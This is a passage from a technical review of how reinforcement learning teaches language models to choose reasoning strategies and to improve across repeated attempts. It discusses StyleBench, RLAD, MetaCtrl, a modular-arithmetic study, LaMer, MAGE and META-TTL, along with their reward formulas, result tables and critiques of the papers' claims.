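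Scores changed little on SVAMP and ASDiv, two sets of word problems that the models had not trained on. The changes ranged from a loss of 0.8 points for Mistral on SVAMP to a gain of 2.9 for Gemma on ASDiv. Both sets are school arithmetic, like GSM8K, but with prompting alone, program of thought was Gemma's best strategy on GSM8K and trailed chain of thought by 14 points on the other two. A preference for programs learned on GSM8K could therefore easily have lowered Gemma's scores on SVAMP and ASDiv. Gemma's scores didn't fall, but the paper doesn't report which strategies it chose, so the reason is unclear.

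### Imitating labels and learning from outcomes

Another option is to reward the selector for right answers instead of training it on labels. In *StyleBench*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained one selector with labels and one with rewards for the same model, Qwen-7B-Instruct, and compared them on the same five tasks. Each selector reads the question and names one of five fixed reasoning styles, and the model then answers in that style. Chain of thought writes out every step, chain-of-draft keeps the steps terse, and sketch-of-thought compresses them into symbols. Tree-of-thought explores several branches and takes a vote, while algorithm-of-thought follows one path and backtracks from dead ends.

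For the supervised selector, the researchers derived a best style for each training question from the results of the fixed styles, then trained the selector to predict it. They trained the other selector with GRPO, using the reward

$$r = \text{Acc} - \lambda C + \gamma N$$

Here Acc is the score for the answer, *C* is the number of tokens used, and *N* is 1 if the selector proposed a style outside the five and the answer was right. The last term encourages the selector to invent styles. The table gives accuracy in percent. AIME is a mathematics competition, and LogiQA tests logical deduction.

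| | AIME | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | Game of 24 | LogiQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.4 | 76.4 | 92.4 | 17.6 | 40.0 | 50.2 |
| Chain-of-draft | 25.6 | 81.2 | 92.8 | 22.8 | 47.8 | 54.0 |
| Sketch-of-thought | 23.4 | 73.0 | 89.8 | 24.4 | 51.8 | 52.5 |
| Tree-of-thought | 23.2 | 75.2 | 91.6 | 16.4 | 32.8 | 47.8 |
| Algorithm-of-thought | 23.4 | 79.8 | 92.0 | 15.4 | 29.4 | 48.0 |
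| Supervised selector | 24.6 | 79.4 | 92.6 | 21.6 | 48.5 | 53.3 |
| GRPO selector | 27.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 | 34.4 | 54.2 | 58.8 |

The supervised selector does slightly worse than always using chain-of-draft. Guo and colleagues conclude that it collapsed into "shallow style preferences", but they don't report how often it chose each style. Its score is within two points of chain-of-draft's on every task. Choosing chain-of-draft nearly every time would produce scores like these, but so could other mixtures of styles.

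Labels can mislead a selector because they leave out how much each choice matters. Suppose ten questions look alike to the selector. On six of them, a terse style and a symbolic style both work, and the label is the terse style because it uses fewer tokens. On the other four, only the symbolic style works. A selector that imitates the labels will favour the terse style, which matches six of the ten labels, and will get six questions right. A selector that learns from outcomes will favour the symbolic style and get all ten right. This problem arises whenever several styles can solve the same question.

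The GRPO selector beats every fixed style on every task. It averages 58.8%, while picking the best fixed style for each task would average 55.2%, so recognizing the task can't explain its whole score. Its biggest lead is on the Game of 24, where it scores 10 points above the best fixed style. It proposed new styles in about 12% of attempts at that game and in under 3% elsewhere. One new style, "Pair-and-Target Search", combines two numbers at a time and checks whether the remaining numbers can bring the result to 24. New styles alone could explain the 10-point lead only if most of the attempts using them solved puzzles that the best fixed style missed.

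Another possibility is that training made the model better at solving problems. The paper's equations give the selector its own parameters, but an appendix describes a single GRPO-trained model that proposes a style and then solves the problem with it. Training a version with the same rewards but only one style would separate this effect from better style selection. The CommonsenseQA results are also inconsistent, because the table shows 73% to 81%, while elsewhere the paper gives a best average of just over 6% for medium-sized models, a group that includes Qwen-7B, and these figures are incompatible unless the two evaluations differed. The researchers tested both selectors only on the five tasks, so the results don't show how either would do on a new kind of problem.

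### Training an adviser separately from the solver

A style name gives the solver little guidance. RLAD, introduced in the first section, trains one model to write short advice and another to solve the problem with it. Qu and colleagues found that this did not work with untrained models in most configurations. Advice helped consistently only when a strong model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote it at some length and the solver was capable enough to follow it. They therefore began by having o4-mini summarise several attempts at each training problem into advice. They kept the advice that raised another model's success rate without giving away the answer, and trained the advice-writing model to imitate it before using reinforcement learning.

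A solver rewarded only for right answers may learn to ignore the advice and solve the problem its own way. To prevent this, the researchers mixed in training prompts without advice and gave every answer to them a reward of zero. On those prompts, only the penalty for drifting from the original model applies, so the solver can increase its reward only by doing better on the prompts with advice.

The fairest comparison for RLAD is with the same solver, Qwen3-1.7B, trained by DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with no advice at any stage. On the AIME 2025 competition, RLAD scored 42.5% averaged over four pieces of advice per problem, and the DAPO model scored 37.9%. RLAD also led by 3.2 points on a set of harder problems and by 1.9 on AMC 2023, an easier competition. The paper's introduction claims an average improvement of 44% over DAPO on AIME 2025, but these scores give a relative gain of 12%. The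 gain is 27% when only the best of the four pieces of advice for each problem is counted, but picking the best piece requires knowing the answers.

Qu and colleagues also gave the trained proposer's advice to o4-mini, which had not been used as a solver in training. o4-mini's accuracy rose from 80.4% to 85.8%. They present this as a weaker model helping a stronger one, and it shows that the advice can help a solver the proposer wasn't trained with. However, the proposer had first learned to write advice by imitating o4-mini, so some of the benefit may come from giving o4-mini the kind of summary it would write itself. A test with o4-mini's own advice would show how much the training added. The result also doesn't show that the advice helps in other subjects, since the researchers trained and tested RLAD on mathematics.

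A single model trained both to propose advice and to solve problems quickly lost the ability to propose advice during reinforcement learning. The paper doesn't establish why. One plausible reason is that the whole attempt gets a single score, with no separate credit for the advice, so a model that can solve the problem directly scores no higher by writing advice first.

Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, also separate the two roles, but they train only the guide. A controller with 4 billion parameters watches a larger reasoning model at work. Whenever the reasoning model finishes a paragraph, the controller chooses one of four actions: continue, think faster, skip to the essentials, or stop and answer. Every action except "continue" adds a sentence to the reasoning model's text, such as a request to keep only the essential derivation. Training used GRPO on 7,500 mathematics problems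 and a single reasoning model, whose weights stayed frozen. The reward for an attempt of length *L* is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.5\,\dfrac{L_{\max} - L}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}} & \text{if the answer is right}\\[2mm] -1 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

where *L*<sub>max</sub> and *L*<sub>min</sub> are the longest and shortest right attempts in the group. Suppose three attempts are right, at 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, and a fourth is wrong at 500. The rewards are 1.5, 1.25, 1 and −1. After subtracting the group's mean, the advantages are about +0.81, +0.56, +0.31 and −1.69, so the shortest attempt receives the lowest score because it is wrong. StyleBench's reward subtracts the cost from every attempt, right or wrong, so on a problem that the model never solves, it favours giving up quickly. In MetaCtrl, a group of wrong answers produces no learning signal.

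Wen and colleagues then attached the controller, without further training, to four other reasoning models. Each row below shows averages across three mathematics benchmarks and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. One of the mathematics benchmarks differs between the first two rows and the rest.

| Reasoning model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the controller | Reduction in tokens |
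|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (used in training) | 53.3% | 59.0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 62.3% | 62.1% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.3% | 54.1% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 70.5% | 50% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.0% | 74.1% | 54% |

The controller also worked outside mathematics. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, accuracy rose by between 0.3 and 3.9 points on the four models tested, with 33% to 72% fewer tokens. The token savings are more dependable than the accuracy gains. The largest accuracy gains were on GPQA Diamond, for models that did badly without the controller. The Llama model, for example, rose from 26.3%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, to 37.4%. Wen and colleagues took most of the results for competing methods from two earlier papers and matched their settings, instead of rerunning every method.

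Unexpectedly, much of what the controller learned in training was when to leave the reasoning model alone. On the hardest problems in the MATH-500 test, the untrained controller asked for faster thinking in 87% of its decisions and chose "continue" in under 1%. After training, it chose "continue" in 77%. Five much larger general-purpose models, used as controllers without this training, all produced lower accuracy. However, none of the ablations replaced the trained choices with random ones at the same rates, so they don't show how much good timing helped.

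MetaCtrl is strong evidence that a learned selector can transfer, but it selects only an amount of effort. It has no action that makes the reasoning model work backward or split the problem into cases. Signs that a model is rechecking an answer it already has probably look similar in algebra, chemistry and code, but the clues that favour one problem-solving strategy over another may be much more specific to a subject.

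### A controlled test with two strategies

Experiments on pretrained models usually don't establish which strategies the model already had. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) addresses this by teaching a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, either one or two ways of doing an invented form of arithmetic. The arithmetic is modulo 11, so numbers wrap around to 0 after 10, and 5 + 8 = 2. The problems use arbitrary symbols instead of digits, which makes the model's existing knowledge of arithmetic less useful.

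There are two types of problem. In an evaluation problem, the model starts from a known number and applies a list of steps. Start with 5, add 8, multiply by 3, and the result is 6. In an inversion problem, it knows the steps and the result and must find the starting number. Either type can be solved forward or backward:

- Forward reasoning applies the steps in order. For evaluation, this takes one small calculation per step. For inversion, the model has to carry an unknown through every step, arrive at 3*x* + 2 = 6, and solve the equation.
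- Backward reasoning undoes the steps, last one first. For inversion, the model starts from 6, undoes the multiplication to get 2, and subtracts 8 to get 5. For evaluation, it has to treat the result as the unknown and again solve an equation at the end.

Each strategy is therefore easy on one type and awkward on the other. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce worked examples. They trained three versions of the model on 2,048 examples each: one on only forward solutions, one on only backward solutions, and one on a random mixture of the two. All the examples had two to five steps. They then trained with GRPO on problems of six to nine steps, rewarding only the final answer.

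After fine-tuning, the three versions looked equally good on short problems, with about 80% right overall. The forward model solved nearly all the evaluation problems and 60% to 65% of the inversions, while the backward model solved nearly all the inversions and 55% to 60% of the evaluations. The mixed model chose a strategy at random and so picked the awkward one about half the time. On problems of six to nine steps, the three versions differed widely (accuracy in percent on new problems):

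| Model and problem type | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning on 2–5 steps | After reinforcement learning on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only, evaluation | 97.1 | 91.7 | 99.3 |
| Forward only, inversion | 10.7 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Backward only, evaluation | 11.9 | 10.1 | 11.6 |
| Backward only, inversion | 38.9 | 25.6 | 96.0 |
| Mixed, evaluation | 64.3 | 91.5 | 97.1 |
| Mixed, inversion | 27.1 | 32.2 | 94.1 |

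Reinforcement learning on the longer problems brought the mixed model to 95.7% overall. (The paper's text gives at least 95% on both types, but the table's figure for inversion is slightly lower.) The forward model reached only 58.3% and the backward model 50.8%, because each mastered its own type but made no progress on the other, staying at 11% to 12%. Random guessing among the 11 possible answers would score 9%, so the awkward strategy is close to useless on long problems.

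Krishnamurthy and colleagues used a simple program to identify the strategy in each of the mixed model's answers. Within about 40 training steps, the model was using forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion. They call this strategy selection and distinguish it from strategy improvement, the slower process of getting better at carrying out a strategy.

The paper describes selection as the main source of the gain, but the table suggests that improvement in the strategies themselves contributed at least as much. The paper reports that reinforcement learning on short problems taught the mixed model to select between strategies without improving either one. The model's overall score on long problems rose 13 points after this training, from 47.0% to 60.0%, and another 36 points after training on long problems. But improving a strategy is of limited use without a second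 one to select. The backward model improved as much on inversion as the mixed model did, and still failed nearly every evaluation problem.

The mixed model practised choosing only on problems of up to five steps, but it scored 91.5% on longer evaluation problems (middle column of the table), almost the same as the forward model's 91.7%. It must have chosen forward reasoning nearly every time. In this case, the choice of strategy carried over to harder problems better than the skill of executing it. (A later section covers models that drop a good strategy when problems get harder.) However, the two types of problem are easy to tell apart, because the starting number is explicitly unknown in an inversion problem. In most real problems, it is less obvious which strategy is suitable.

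In a further experiment, evaluation problems made up 75% or 90% of the training set. The mixed model still reached nearly perfect accuracy, and its use of forward reasoning rose to match the share of evaluation problems. The model had learned to match each problem to a strategy, although counting strategies alone could suggest that it had learned a general preference for forward reasoning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that a similar effect may explain why habits such as backtracking become more common in models like DeepSeek-R1 after reinforcement learning.

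Other studies have found that reinforcement learning settles on a single approach. Krishnamurthy and colleagues report that models converged on one output format, not always the best one, in Zhao and colleagues (2025), and on the most accurate strategy in Tsilivis and colleagues (2025). Converging makes sense if one strategy is best on every problem. No strategy is best on every problem in the modular arithmetic task, so a model gains a lot by choosing a strategy for each problem.

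Even so, the model doesn't always learn to choose between strategies. At the learning rate used in the main experiments, the mixed model finished with an average reward of 96% to 98% under all four combinations of the other settings. With a learning rate five times higher, it finished between 51% and 54% in three of the four combinations. A model with only one strategy scores roughly the same, so the mixed model may have settled on one strategy before learning when to use the other. The paper doesn't report which strategies the model used in those runs.

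### New strategies or existing ones?

In these experiments, reinforcement learning never produced a strategy that the worked examples lacked. Researchers disagree more broadly about whether it can give language models new reasoning abilities. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) as evidence that training mainly "sharpens" a model, making it more likely to produce successful lines of reasoning that it could already produce. As evidence against this view, they cite *ProRL* (2025), in which new reasoning abilities appear to emerge when training continues for longer on challenging problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) also argues that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve. Krishnamurthy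 and colleagues leave the question open and call it perhaps the most important one their work raises.

Single-attempt accuracy can't show whether training has given a model new solutions or made existing ones more frequent. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts before training and 60% afterwards. With 256 attempts, the untrained model would already have a 99% chance of solving it at least once. Researchers therefore often report pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If training raises single-attempt accuracy but leaves pass@*k* unchanged when *k* is large, it has probably made existing solutions more frequent without adding any.

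Pass@*k* has its own weakness because it counts lucky guesses. In arithmetic modulo 11, a model that guesses at random has a 95% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 32 attempts. When guessing is this likely to succeed, researchers have to examine the reasoning as well as the answers, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues did with their program for identifying strategies.

Part of the disagreement may also come from treating a strategy as either present or absent, without considering how rarely the model uses it. GRPO can reinforce a strategy only after the model has sampled it. In the modular arithmetic experiments, one pass through the 1,024 training problems, with eight attempts at each, produces 8,192 attempts. A strategy the model uses once in a thousand attempts would turn up about eight times. One it uses once in a million would almost certainly not turn up, so a short training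 run would give the same result as if the strategy didn't exist. A much longer run might find it and make it common. The sharpening results and the *ProRL* results could therefore both be right about the training runs they describe.

The forward-only model may be a case of this kind. Qwen2.5 had presumably seen many equations solved by undoing operations before Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned it on 2,048 forward solutions. The fine-tuning may have made backward reasoning extremely rare in this task without erasing it. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 500 to 1,000 steps of GRPO did not bring it back, though more training might.

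People also disagree about what counts as a new strategy. If a model can do two operations separately and learns to chain them, the chain could reasonably count as new or as an extension of an old strategy. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested this with problems made of several linked parts. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts when the worked examples included chains of two. If the examples contained no chains, the model made no progress, even though it could solve each part alone. They acknowledge that this conflicts with *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. The two studies used different synthetic tasks, and it isn't clear which result is more typical.

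Adding the missing strategy to the worked examples is much easier than relying on reinforcement learning to discover it. In the modular arithmetic task, replacing about half of the 2,048 forward solutions with backward ones raised the final score from 58.3% to 95.7%, with no change to the reinforcement learning that followed.

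## How do agents learn to explore and to improve between attempts?

Most of the training methods covered so far base the reward on a single attempt. But an agent that fails can often try again, and it may learn something from the failure that makes the next attempt succeed. Meta-reinforcement learning rewards an agent for its results over several attempts at the same task. Here, the inner loop from the first section is a series of attempts in which the agent learns about one task, and the outer loop adjusts the model to improve this learning. Researchers have applied similar ideas to the written instructions that guide an agent's revisions between attempts and to the choice of the next experiment in a research project.

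### Why training on single attempts produces a fixed policy

An episode is one attempt at a task from start to finish, and a policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected reward in one episode:

$$J_{\text{single}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma_{\text{step}}^{\,t}\, r_t\right]$$

Here *r<sub>t</sub>* is the reward at step *t*, and γ<sub>step</sub>, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent may still explore during an episode if that helps it win the same episode, but it gets no reward for an action that loses the episode and reveals something useful for the next one. The agent also starts every attempt from the same text, with no record of the previous attempt, so it tends to repeat its choices.

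*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* extends the sum over a trial of *N* episodes at the same task. If *g<sub>0</sub><sup>(n)</sup>* is the discounted sum of the rewards in attempt *n*, counting attempts from 0, the objective is

$$J_{\text{meta}} = \mathbb{E}\left[g_0^{(0)} + \gamma_{\text{traj}}\, g_0^{(1)} + \dots + \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,N-1}\, g_0^{(N-1)}\right]$$

The second discount, γ<sub>traj</sub>, sets how much the reward from a later attempt counts. Every attempt starts from the same state, and the trial ends at the first success. The agent can read a record of its earlier attempts, so it can change its behaviour between attempts.

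Suppose a key lies in one of ten drawers, and an agent has two attempts to find it. In each attempt, the agent has time either to open three drawers or to read a note that identifies the right drawer. The key stays in the same drawer for both attempts, finding it earns a reward of 1, and γ<sub>step</sub> is 1.

| Plan | Success on the first attempt | Success within two attempts | Total if γ<sub>traj</sub> = 0.6 | Total if γ<sub>traj</sub> = 0.3 |
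|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the same three drawers each time | 30% | 30% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Open three drawers, then three others | 30% | 60% | 0.48 | **0.39** |
| Read the note, then open the right drawer | 0% | 100% | **0.60** | 0.30 |

Under the single-episode objective, reading the note scores 0 and opening drawers scores 0.3, so training discourages the agent from reading the note. Over two attempts with a discount of 0.6, reading the note is the best plan, even though the first attempt always fails. With a discount of 0.3, the second attempt counts for too little, and opening drawers is better again. The two plans score the same when γ<sub>traj</sub> is 3/7, or about 0.43.

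To train on this objective, the algorithm has to give credit to individual actions. It scores an action at step *t* of attempt *n* by the rewards that follow in the same attempt, *g<sub>t</sub><sup>(n)</sup>*, plus the discounted rewards of later attempts:

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

Reading the note earns 0 in the current attempt and 0.6 from the next one. But if the agent never reads the note during training, it won't learn to do so under either objective.

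### Training an agent over three attempts

The paper's method, LaMer, works as follows:

1. The agent attempts a task, such as clearing a MineSweeper board.
2. If it fails, the system tells it so and asks it to write a reflection, which identifies its mistakes and sets out a short plan for the next attempt.
3. The agent starts again from the same state, with its earlier actions and reflections in its context. It gets up to three attempts.
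4. The training algorithm scores every action by the formula above, compares eight trials at the same task, and updates the model's weights. It also trains the model to write better reflections, using the reward from the attempt that follows each one.
5. At test time, the first three steps continue but the weights no longer change. The agent adapts only through the text in its context.

LaMer's developers used Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to compare LaMer with several ordinary reinforcement learning methods. The strongest of these was GiGPO, a variant of GRPO for tasks with many steps that also compares actions taken from the same state. GiGPO sampled 24 independent attempts per task, to match LaMer's eight trials of three attempts each. LaMer still took about twice as long to train, because the attempts in a trial have to run one after another.

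The first three test environments were Sokoban, MineSweeper and Webshop. In Sokoban, the player pushes two boxes onto targets on a 6×6 board and can't pull them back out of corners. MineSweeper also has a 6×6 board, with three hidden mines. Webshop is a simulated online store where the agent must buy a product that matches a description. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts.

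| Environment | Training | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

The GiGPO agent gains at most about three points from two more attempts. On MineSweeper and Webshop, where the agent can't see everything at the start, LaMer does worse on the first attempt and much better by the second, as in the drawer example. The GiGPO agent is therefore the better choice in those two environments when the task must be done in a single attempt. On Sokoban, where the whole board is visible, LaMer does no worse on the first attempt.

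The preprint of *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* and the anonymous version submitted to ICLR 2026 give different headline gains for LaMer, although the results table is the same. The preprint's abstract gives gains of 11 points on Sokoban, 14 on MineSweeper and 19 on Webshop. The last two are swapped, since the table shows LaMer leading GiGPO by 19 points on MineSweeper and 14 on Webshop. The ICLR submission gives gains of more than 13 points on Sokoban and more than 20 on each of the other two. Those figures fit LaMer's improvement between its first and third attempts (13.5, 30.3 and 21.3 points), not its lead over GiGPO.

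Part of the lead comes from LaMer having a memory, which the GiGPO agent lacked in the main comparison. When the researchers gave the GiGPO agent its past actions and reflections at test time, its score after three attempts rose to 47.9% on Sokoban and 60.4% on MineSweeper, and fell slightly to 74.0% on Webshop. LaMer still led by 8, 14 and 15 points, respectively. But the GiGPO agent had never practised with such a memory, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the multi-attempt reward from that of practice using a memory.

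Varied guessing may account for another part of the improvement between attempts. Ordinary training made the agent's behaviour more repetitive, while LaMer preserved more of the original model's variety. Variety helps even if the agent learns nothing between attempts. In the drawer example, an agent that opens three random drawers each time finds the key within two attempts 51% of the time, compared with 30% for one that always opens the same three. Running the trained LaMer agent with its memory erased between attempts would show how much of its improvement comes from variety, but the researchers don't report such a test.

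Reflections helped much more in Sokoban than in Webshop. LaMer solved 56.4% of Sokoban puzzles with only reflections in memory and 34.8% with only past actions. The corresponding figures were 80.5% and 69.5% for MineSweeper boards, and 92.8% and 89.3% for Webshop tasks. GiGPO solved 44.1% of Sokoban puzzles, more than LaMer did with only past actions, so training over several attempts did not help there unless the agent also wrote down what had gone wrong. The reflections are not always sound. In one MineSweeper example, the agent recommends a square because it is not next to any open square, and then cites the number on an open square beside it.

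Results with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, complicate the explanation. On MineSweeper the pattern was similar, with LaMer at 65.6% after three attempts and GiGPO at 42.2%. On Sokoban, LaMer led by 20.3% to 6.3% after three attempts, but it was already ahead by 17.6% to 5.9% on the first, so most of its lead did not come from learning between attempts.

All these tests require the environment to reset to exactly the same state and the agent to find out that it failed. In Minesweeper, the mines stay in place between attempts, so an agent that has hit one knows to avoid that square next time. But an agent that has emailed the wrong person can't go back to before it sent the email and try again.

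### Harder boards and new household tasks

The researchers also tested the trained LaMer and GiGPO agents on Sokoban boards with up to five boxes and MineSweeper boards with up to six mines. Both agents did worse as difficulty rose, but LaMer stayed ahead. On the hardest boards, it led by 10 points on Sokoban and 5 on MineSweeper. The MineSweeper lead was down from 19 points at the trained difficulty, although gaps tend to shrink when both scores are low. The test could have shown LaMer falling behind GiGPO, but it covers only boards with more boxes or mines under the same rules.

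The test on ALFWorld, the simulated household described in the first section, used new types of task. The agents trained on four types and met two others only at test time (success rates in percent):

| Task | In training? | Prompting only | Ordinary reinforcement learning | LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place an object | Yes | 91.9 | 95.5 | 97.7 |
| Examine an object in light | Yes | 52.9 | 83.0 | 100.0 |
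| Clean and place | Yes | 48.4 | 67.9 | 90.2 |
| Heat and place | Yes | 44.8 | 86.6 | 89.5 |
| Cool and place | No | 42.8 | 58.1 | 81.0 |
| Pick up and place two objects | No | 21.2 | 36.0 | 50.2 |

Ordinary training raised the scores on both new tasks by about 15 points, and LaMer raised them by 38 and 29. The untrained model's scores were high enough that training could have lowered them substantially, so the test could also have shown harm. But the new tasks are close to the old ones. Cooling an object takes nearly the same steps as heating it, with a fridge in place of a microwave, and placing two objects means doing a trained task twice in one episode.

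LaMer's lead over ordinary training was 23 and 14 points on the new tasks, and 17 and 22 points on two of the trained ones (examining and cleaning). LaMer may therefore benefit from learning between attempts on all tasks, without being especially good at new ones. The researchers don't break down the results by attempt, which would help show whether this is the case. They claim transfer only to harder versions of an environment and to fairly similar domains, and leave completely new environments to future work.

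### Adapting to an opponent

In a game against another player, an agent can use its early attempts to look for the opponent's weaknesses. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to do this in two small games. In tic-tac-toe, the training opponents included a random player, players with favourite patterns, and a program using Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which picks moves by simulating many continuations. In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and one round of betting, the opponents were conservative, aggressive or in between. The agent played three games against the same opponent without being told its type, and wrote a reflection after each game.

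MAGE rewards improvement from one game to the next. If *R*(τ<sub>n</sub>) is the result of game *n* and *R*(τ<sub>0</sub>) = 0, the reward after that game is

$$\mathcal{R}_n = R(\tau_n) - R(\tau_{n-1})$$

A win is worth 10, a draw 0 and a loss −10. An agent that loses, then draws, then wins receives rewards of −10, +10 and +10, since each reward after the first is the change from the previous result. The rewards sum to 10, the result of the last game, because the earlier results cancel out. Training also discounts later games by 0.6, so the early ones keep some weight. In the drawer example, an agent under this objective would have less reason to gamble on a lucky first guess.

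MAGE succeeded in 67.2% of its final games of tic-tac-toe against a tree-search opponent of the kind used in training, compared with 60.2% for LaMer and 41.4% for GiGPO. Yang and colleagues then tested MAGE against two unseen opponents. It drew 81.2% of first games and 100% of last games against a stronger version of the tree-search player. In poker, its success rate reached 50.8% against an opponent using counterfactual regret minimization, a method that finds strategies with almost no weaknesses. The researchers describe this rate as the theoretical limit.

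These results are weak evidence that the agent can exploit an unfamiliar opponent, because neither opponent has much to exploit. A player can at best draw against a perfect tic-tac-toe opponent, and that takes only sound defence. The tests also leave little room for a better agent to score higher. In an ablation, a version of MAGE that normalized the training signal differently also reached about 50.8% in poker. Even against the training opponents in poker, the untrained model scored 64.8% with simple prompting, while MAGE and GiGPO both scored 65.6%. The tests could reveal a blunder in either game, but not a failure to notice and use a new weakness. Testing for that would require an unseen opponent with an exploitable habit of its own.

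Tests on single-player tasks had more room for failure. MAGE trained on Sokoban with two boxes and scored 77.3% there. It scored 91.4% with one box and 46.1% with three, beating GiGPO on both. On a shifted set of Webshop tasks, MAGE scored 96.1% and GiGPO scored 68.8%, but Yang and colleagues do not explain how those tasks differ from the training tasks.

Yang and colleagues also trained LaMer and found less benefit than its developers had. LaMer scored below GiGPO on Sokoban (68.8% against 71.9%) and Webshop (70.3% against 79.7%), and slightly above it on ALFWorld. One difference is that Yang and colleagues let the model reason at length before acting, while LaMer's developers turned that mode off. GiGPO scored much higher on Sokoban in Yang and colleagues' runs than in the developers', either because of the longer reasoning or because the agents had more attempts. As with the rival versions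 of Meta-Reasoner in the second section, the disagreement suggests that LaMer's advantage depends on the set-up.

In one of MAGE's ablations, Yang and colleagues trained a version that played several episodes with reflections but received credit only within each episode. It improved from one attempt to the next but finished with lower success rates than the full method. This suggests that the reward across attempts helps beyond practice with a memory, a question the LaMer experiments leave open.

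### Learning the instructions for self-improvement

LaMer and MAGE change the model's weights. Lou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *META-TTL*, leave all weights fixed and learn a text instead. In their system, one model, the actor, attempts a task. Between attempts, a second model, the meta-agent, reads the record of what happened and rewrites the actor's instructions. The meta-agent follows instructions of its own, called the meta-prompt, which tell it how to diagnose failures and what advice to give. Lou and colleagues treat the meta-prompt as the thing to learn, through a search that they call reflective meta-training:

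1. The system picks a training task and runs a full session of several attempts with the current meta-prompt.
2. A language model reads the session, lists facts specific to the task, and separately identifies faults in how the meta-agent gave advice. It then proposes a revised meta-prompt.
3. The system tries the revision on a set of validation tasks. If it does better on balance than the current meta-prompt, it replaces it. The comparison rescales each task's scores by how much they have varied so far, so that one easily improved game doesn't dominate.

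A session's score gives more weight to later attempts. If *J<sub>k</sub>* is the reward of attempt *k* out of *K*, and *J*<sub>max</sub> is the highest possible reward, the score is

$$\text{W-AUC} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} k\, J_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} k\, J_{\max}}$$

When each attempt is scored out of 10, a session that scores 0, 5 and then 10 gets 0.67, while one that scores 10, 5 and then 0 gets 0.33. Both average 5 points per attempt, but only the first session improves.

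The search ran for 12 to 15 rounds on each benchmark and cost about $30 to $70 in model fees. The main experiments used Gemini-3-Flash as the actor and GPT-5 as the meta-agent. Jericho is a collection of text adventure games, WebArena-Lite tests agents on copies of working websites, and τ²-bench simulates customer service. The table gives average W-AUC. The "unoptimized" column is the fairest comparison because it uses the same two models and differs only in the meta-prompt.

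| Test | Same instructions every time | Unoptimized meta-prompt | Best competing method | Meta-TTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jericho, three training games | 0.195 | 0.215 | 0.323 | 0.396 |
| Jericho, three new games | 0.228 | 0.286 | 0.325 | 0.414 |
| WebArena-Lite, training sites | 0.563 | 0.567 | 0.619 | 0.693 |
| WebArena-Lite, two new sites | 0.694 | 0.722 | 0.728 | 0.766 |
| τ²-bench, new telecom domain | 0.272 | 0.433 | 0.525 | 0.583 |

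On Jericho, the "in-distribution" test uses the same games the system learned from, so only the new games show whether the learning generalises. WebArena-Lite's in-distribution test is stricter because it uses new tasks on the training sites. Learning the meta-prompt added 0.128 on the new Jericho games and 0.150 in the telecom domain, but only 0.044 on the new websites, where fixed instructions already did fairly well.

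The new games revealed failures in other methods. On Zork 3, the actor scored 0.356 with fixed instructions but only 0.248 when the unoptimized meta-agent rewrote them, so advice from one attempt made later attempts worse. Meta-TTL scored 0.427 there, about the same as the best competing method's 0.423. It led more clearly on the other two games, Balances and Library. With only three new games, the average depends heavily on each one.

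The new games differ moderately from the training games. They have different maps and puzzles but the same typed commands and style of play, and Zork 3 is a sequel in the same series as one of the training games. They are new only in that the search didn't use them. The Zork games are decades old and widely documented, so the models' pretraining data may have included text about them, though the unoptimized version had the same advantage. Each benchmark has its own meta-prompt, and Lou and colleagues don't test whether the one learned from text adventures also works on website tasks. That test would show whether the system has learned to improve in general or only at one kind of task.

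But much of what the search found would make sense outside games. The Jericho meta-prompt instructs the meta-agent to keep the best route so far, change one thing at a time, and try risky experiments where failure would lose few points. It also instructs the meta-agent to treat advice the actor ignored as untested, so that a failure doesn't count against a plan the actor never followed. The WebArena-Lite meta-prompt has similar rules, and others about buttons, page lists and time limits.

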